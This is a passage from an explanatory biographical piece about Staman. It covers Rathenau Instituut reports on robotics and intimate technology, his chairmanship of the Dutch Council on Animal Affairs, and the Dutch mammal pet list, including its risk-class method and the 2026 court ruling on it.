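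The researchers' recommendations in the brief are much firmer. They wanted politicians to decide which tasks robots should and should not do, because only then could the country steer the technology and benefit from it. They called for an international ban on armed robots that decide for themselves to kill, because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for what goes wrong, and a robot can't be. They also wanted the government to consider making driver aids compulsory, including a system that forces drivers to keep to the speed limit. Studies had found that the public would accept this, though officials often said it would not.

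They were more sceptical about robots in care. They thought innovation was too slow for robots to solve staff shortages, and that robots and remote care would shift work around more than replace staff. They advised politicians to deal with privacy and liability early.

The book was written when expectations of robots were high. Royakkers and colleagues report that South Korea's information ministry expected every family to own a robot by 2020, which did not happen. The researchers themselves considered the autonomous car realistic for 2030, but by late 2026 the American company Waymo was already running paid rides without a driver in several US cities. Companies are still trying out humanoid robots in factories, and these robots are not yet a normal part of home life or care.

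Neither the foreword nor Staman's column and lists state a position on advanced AI or its risks. The foreword comes closest when it describes an autonomous machine with social and moral skills as the engineer's ultimate dream.

### Intimate technology

In January 2014 the institute published *Intimate technology* (Van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues, 2014), which Staman did not co-write. The report describes technology that comes closer to people than a household robot does. These devices are used between people, on them and inside them, collect information about them and take on human traits. Examples in the institute's annual report include the sex robot Roxxxy, the therapy robot seal Paro, and coaching apps on mobile phones.

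The researchers thought such technology could give people more control over their lives, but could also give companies, governments and other citizens new ways to influence them. In the policy brief that accompanied the report, Rathenau Instituut's *Strijd om onze intimiteit*, they therefore advised the cabinet to set up a state commission that would examine the consequences for fundamental rights, including property and freedom of thought and conscience. They also wanted the cabinet to promote "technological citizenship", reconsider ratifying the 1997 convention on biomedicine and raise the subject at European level.

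The English version, Rathenau Instituut's *Struggle for our intimacy*, asks which social tasks people can humanely delegate to machines. The robot book asked a similar question, but the researchers now suggested where to look for an answer. Politicians could build on their experience with privacy and medical ethics, because information technology was merging with the life sciences and bringing medical techniques into everyday life. Staman would probably have approved, since this borrows from one field to help another, but his own list for 2014 hardly touches the subject. It mentions privacy and fundamental rights only among the many ideas that were no longer sacred.

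The report was the institute's most downloaded publication of 2014, with 1,140 downloads. That autumn the Senate requested a study on digital ethics, a more modest step than the state commission the researchers wanted.

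## Animal policy posts after retirement, 2015 to 2026

After retiring in early 2015, Staman worked as an independent consultant. Sol and Knijff mention the consultancy in their 2018 interview but name no clients or assignments. He later took two public posts, both dealing with subjects he had handled at the ministry. In December 2017 he became chair of the Council on Animal Affairs. From July 2019 he also chaired the Adviescollege huis- en hobbydierenlijst, which advises on which animals people may keep as pets or as a hobby.

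Both bodies only give advice, and ministers make the decisions. A chair can guide the discussion but cannot ban a practice or allow a species.

### The Council on Animal Affairs

The Council on Animal Affairs consists of independent experts who advise the agriculture minister on request or on their own initiative. Staman's predecessors as chair included two fellow vets, Henk Vaarkamp and Frauke Ohl.

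Under Staman, the Council on Animal Affairs returned to biotechnology, a subject he knew from the dispute over Herman the bull. In June 2019 it held a hearing with COGEM, the Dutch commission on genetic modification, about animals altered with CRISPR-Cas, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In November 2021 it published a memorandum on growing human organs, tissues and cells in animals.

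The Council on Animal Affairs' work on livestock is easier to connect to government policy. In July 2020 it advised on circular agriculture, in which farmers reuse waste and try to lose as few nutrients as possible, for example by feeding animals leftovers from food production. *Animal welfare in circular agriculture* (2020) mainly recommended putting animal welfare first in this transition and using it to build a humane livestock sector. The council had found that little was known about how the change would affect farm animals.

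Seven months later the agriculture minister, Carola Schouten, asked the council what "humane livestock farming" and "positive animal welfare" meant. Positive welfare means that an animal has good experiences as well as being spared bad ones. According to the Council on Animal Affairs (2021), Schouten also asked which needs farmers had to meet and how to measure whether they had. Her ministry's starting point was that farmers should adapt housing to the animals and stop physically altering animals to fit the housing. The council answered with six guiding principles, which it presented in English in June 2022.

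Humane livestock farming was also the aim of the 2020 report, so the minister may have taken the idea from it. But the ministry already had its own animal welfare plans, and the request alone doesn't prove that the report prompted it.

Henk Jan Ormel succeeded Staman on 1 February 2026 for a four-year term, with the approval of the ministers of agriculture and health. Ormel is also a vet and worked for many years in a mixed practice. He sat in the lower house for the Christian Democrats (CDA) from 2002 to 2012, then worked for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations until 2022, and was briefly a member of the European Parliament in 2024. The Council on Animal Affairs notes that he has also chaired the central committee on animal experiments since September 2024.

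### Hunger, insecticides and circular agriculture

The council's advice is the work of many people, so it isn't a reliable guide to what its chair thought. Staman gave some of his own opinions in the 2018 interview, about half a year after he became chair.

One post concerned the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve on reclaimed land where cattle, horses and deer lived with little human help and many starved in hard winters. The Dutch were arguing about whether to feed them. Staman thought people should not be too quick to call the reserve a wilderness. He preferred the term "scientific nature", meaning a place where people have set out to restore natural processes. He considered the starvation a real problem and did not think an appeal to natural processes was enough to justify it.

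This is a reasonable objection, since people put up the fence and the animals can't leave to look for food. But it doesn't settle what the managers should have done. They could have fed the animals, shot some before winter or kept smaller herds, and Staman did not choose between these.

He was firmer about insecticides and wanted their preventive use to end. He said that pesticides had already turned up in human embryos, and that bees could no longer find their way home because the chemicals impaired their cognition. He cited no studies for either claim. His model was the antibiotics policy, an approach he said was clearly working. He greatly respected the Dutch veterinary association's part in that policy, although he was no longer a member.

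He added that he did not see other professions doing something similar any time soon, which suggests a problem with his comparison. Vets prescribe antibiotics, so a profession with its own standards controls farmers' access to them. If no profession controls access to insecticides in this way, the government would have to introduce such a control or find another way to cut use.

Staman's remarks on circular agriculture are harder to separate from the position of the Council on Animal Affairs. On 25 June 2021 he told EurSafe, a European conference on the ethics of food and farming, that animal welfare was a blind spot in the debate. He spoke as the council's chair, according to its *Animal welfare is a blind spot in discussions about circular agriculture* (2021), and the council had made much the same point a year earlier.

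Staman also wrote a paper with Meijboom and two others on the neglect of animal welfare in circular agriculture. *Implications for animal welfare of food system changes towards circular agriculture* attributes this neglect partly to the concept of animal welfare itself, partly to what the law and the market currently make possible, and partly to how people frame circular agriculture. Closing cycles is an ecological aim, while people usually treat animal welfare as a social one, so a plan can achieve its ecological aim without anyone asking how the animals fare. The paper argues that this is bad for the animals and endangers circular agriculture itself.

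### Why the Netherlands has a pet list

The pet list works much like the "no, unless" rule for genetically modified animals in the 1990s. The law forbids people to keep any mammal that the minister has not put on the list. This is meant to protect the animals' welfare and limit danger to people.

An earlier animal law already contained such a rule in 1992, but it never took effect. Later governments tried several times to devise a workable way of judging species, a task described as complicated and difficult in a July 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer.

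European law is one reason for the difficulty. A ban on keeping a species also restricts trade in it, and the European Union protects the free movement of goods. The EU's Court of Justice allows such a restriction to protect human or animal health, but only if the government selects species by objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Staatscourant (2024) explains that the selection must also rest on excellent, transparent and independent scientific advice. A minister who just listed the animals that seemed suitable would probably lose in court.

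### The advisory board and its chair

The government therefore wanted a separate board of scientists. According to Staatscourant's *Besluit instelling Adviescollege huis- en hobbydierenlijst* (2020), a popular pet might turn out to carry the same risks as an animal that few people would accept in a home, and the board had to be free of any appearance of influence when it reported such a result. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not have a substantial interest in whether a species is allowed. Existing advisory councils did not have enough zoologists for the work.

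The royal decree *Besluit van 31 augustus 2020, nr. 2020001704* (Staatscourant, 2020) appointed Staman and five others for four years from 22 July 2019. They had started more than a year before the king signed it, because the minister had to decide on three species by 10 January 2020 and the members first needed practice with the new method. The chair was paid for about a fifth of a full-time job.

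The government said it had chosen the members for their knowledge of zoology. Staman was a vet and a lawyer, and the government gave no separate reason in the decree for making him chair. His experience of running an institute that had to stay independent of its minister may have counted, but this is a guess. Some of the other members had sat on the Wageningen committee that designed the assessment method. The government valued this continuity, although it meant that these members were applying a method they had helped to write.

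A second decree, Staatscourant's *Besluit instelling en benoeming Adviescollege huis- en hobbydierenlijst 2023* (2024), reappointed the same six people for two years from 22 July 2023. Staatscourant's *Besluit van 4 juli 2025, nr. 25001526* (2025) extended the board to 22 July 2027 and changed the fee for guest experts, but it did not change the members' two-year term. The notices therefore show Staman as chair until 22 July 2025, and it is unclear whether he stayed on.

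Decrees like these are good evidence for dates, tasks and pay, but they don't record how Staman ran meetings or whether he ever persuaded the board to change its position.

### How the board judged mammals

The board looked at five kinds of risk. One is danger to people, through injury or disease. The others relate to the animal's feeding, its use of space and need for safety, its body temperature and its social behaviour. The board started from the animal's characteristics and needs, and did not consider the keeper's skill.

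The Adviescollege huis- en hobbydierenlijst later set out the procedure in *Toetsingskader positieflijst reptielen*, a draft method for reptiles that builds on the one for mammals. Two experts, working independently, first decide whether the species has thoroughly domesticated populations. If so, they judge the domesticated form rather than its wild ancestor. They then answer yes-or-no questions about risk factors, grouped by category, such as whether the species has to hibernate or spends much of the day looking for food. A single yes marks the whole category as a risk, and the number of marked categories determines the animal's risk class.

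The board counts risk categories because experiments show that animals under several kinds of stress at once develop more serious problems. It does not weigh one factor against another, because it thinks science has no reliable common measure for the severity of animal suffering. This makes the assessment easier to repeat and check. The drawback is that mild and severe risks count the same, except that a reptile species that poses a serious danger to people goes straight into the highest class.

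The classes for mammals ran from A, the lowest risk, to F. The board assessed more than 300 species and advised the minister to allow those in A, B and C. An animal in class C has risks in two of the five categories, which the board thought acceptable. It also advised allowing domesticated species whatever their class, because people have more experience and better facilities for keeping them, and breeding has adapted them to life near humans.

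The second rule made a large difference. According to the animal rescue organisation AAP, people may keep the brown rat, which is in class F, but not the chinchilla, which is in the lower class E. The government made explicit in 2025 that the permission covers only domesticated rats.

### What the minister adopted

The two rules together produced a list of 29 species. The minister, Piet Adema, adopted all of them and added the desert dormouse. Scientists knew too little about it to classify it exactly, but it belonged at least in class C and nobody had shown that it belonged higher. The list of thirty, published in Staatscourant's *Besluit huis- en hobbydierenlijst* (2024), took effect on 1 July 2024. It includes dogs, cats, rabbits and horses, as well as the alpaca, the water buffalo and several gerbil species.

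People who already had an unlisted mammal could keep it until it died, provided they prevented it from breeding. They also had to show that they owned it before the list took effect. They could use a chip or an old vet's bill for this, but not a statement from a neighbour.

Adema exempted fallow deer and red deer from the ban, although neither is on the list, because Dutch deer parks have a long history and social value and because so many people keep these animals. An existing dromedary farm could also continue. The exemption for deer had little to do with the risk classes. Adema took the scientific advice and then made a political choice, which fits Staman and Slob's 2012 argument that evidence can inform policy but seldom settles it.

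### Objections and court cases

Keepers and organisations soon challenged the list before the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (CBb), a high court for economic administrative law. Around the time of a first hearing in July 2024, the ministry promised not to enforce the breeding ban against a few keepers for the time being, according to Directoraat-generaal Agro's *Beslisnota bij antwoorden op Kamevragen over handhaving op de huis- en hobbydierenlijst* (2024).

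One of the challengers, Stichting Animalia, submitted a counter-report. According to the summary in Ministerie van LVVN's *Beslisnota bij antwoord op verzoek om reactie op Tegenrapport over de houdbaarheid* (2025), the foundation argued that the list was unnecessary and that the people behind it had not worked independently, openly or expertly. The criticism was aimed partly at the board Staman had chaired. When members of parliament asked for a response, the state secretary declined to give one while the case was ongoing. The court held further hearings in July and December 2025.

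It ruled on 28 May 2026. The next state secretary, Erkens (2026), in *Antwoorden op de Kamervragen over de uitspraak van het College van Beroep*, told parliament that the court had rejected the complaints about the board's independence and expertise. It had also found the method scientifically sound and in line with European law. Erkens was defending his own ministry's list, but he also reported where the ministry had lost. He had to decide again on twelve species:

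- For the dromedary, yak, chinchilla, Russian dwarf hamster and white-tailed porcupine, he had to consider whether there were administrative reasons to allow them although they are not thoroughly domesticated.
- For the cotton rat, he had to look again at the risk of disease.
- For six other species, he had to reconsider the objections.

Van der Plas (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Van der Plas (BBB) aan de Staatssecretaris*, argued that the rulings showed the assessment had gone wrong. She thought a strictly scientific method would have excluded even dogs, cats and horses, and that the government had allowed them through an administrative exception. Erkens answered that the domestication rule was itself scientific and that the board had applied it consistently. He seems to be right about this, since the court accepted the rule. But Van der Plas had a point about the five species, because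 the court wanted the government to consider more than the science.

In *Uitspraak huis- en hobbydierenlijst belangrijke stap maar Europese aanpak blijft nodig*, the animal welfare group IFAW welcomed the outcome and called for a reptile list and common European rules. It argued that without such rules, animals that the Dutch may not keep will still reach the market through other countries.

Work on reptiles had already started. In a letter of November 2024, the state secretary asked the board for advice on a list (Eerste Kamer, 2024). The board's draft method adds humidity and light to the risks, because reptiles depend heavily on their surroundings. It gives the example of racers, snakes that travel long distances in search of food. In captivity they keep searching even when fed regularly, and often injure their heads against the terrarium walls.

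The board tested the draft on about thirty species and put it out for public comment. One respondent to the Internetconsultatie, a vet and biologist with long experience of captive reptiles, called the draft's scientific basis very thin and thought its authors knew too little about reptiles and how people keep them. The court ruled only on mammals, so its ruling does not resolve this criticism.
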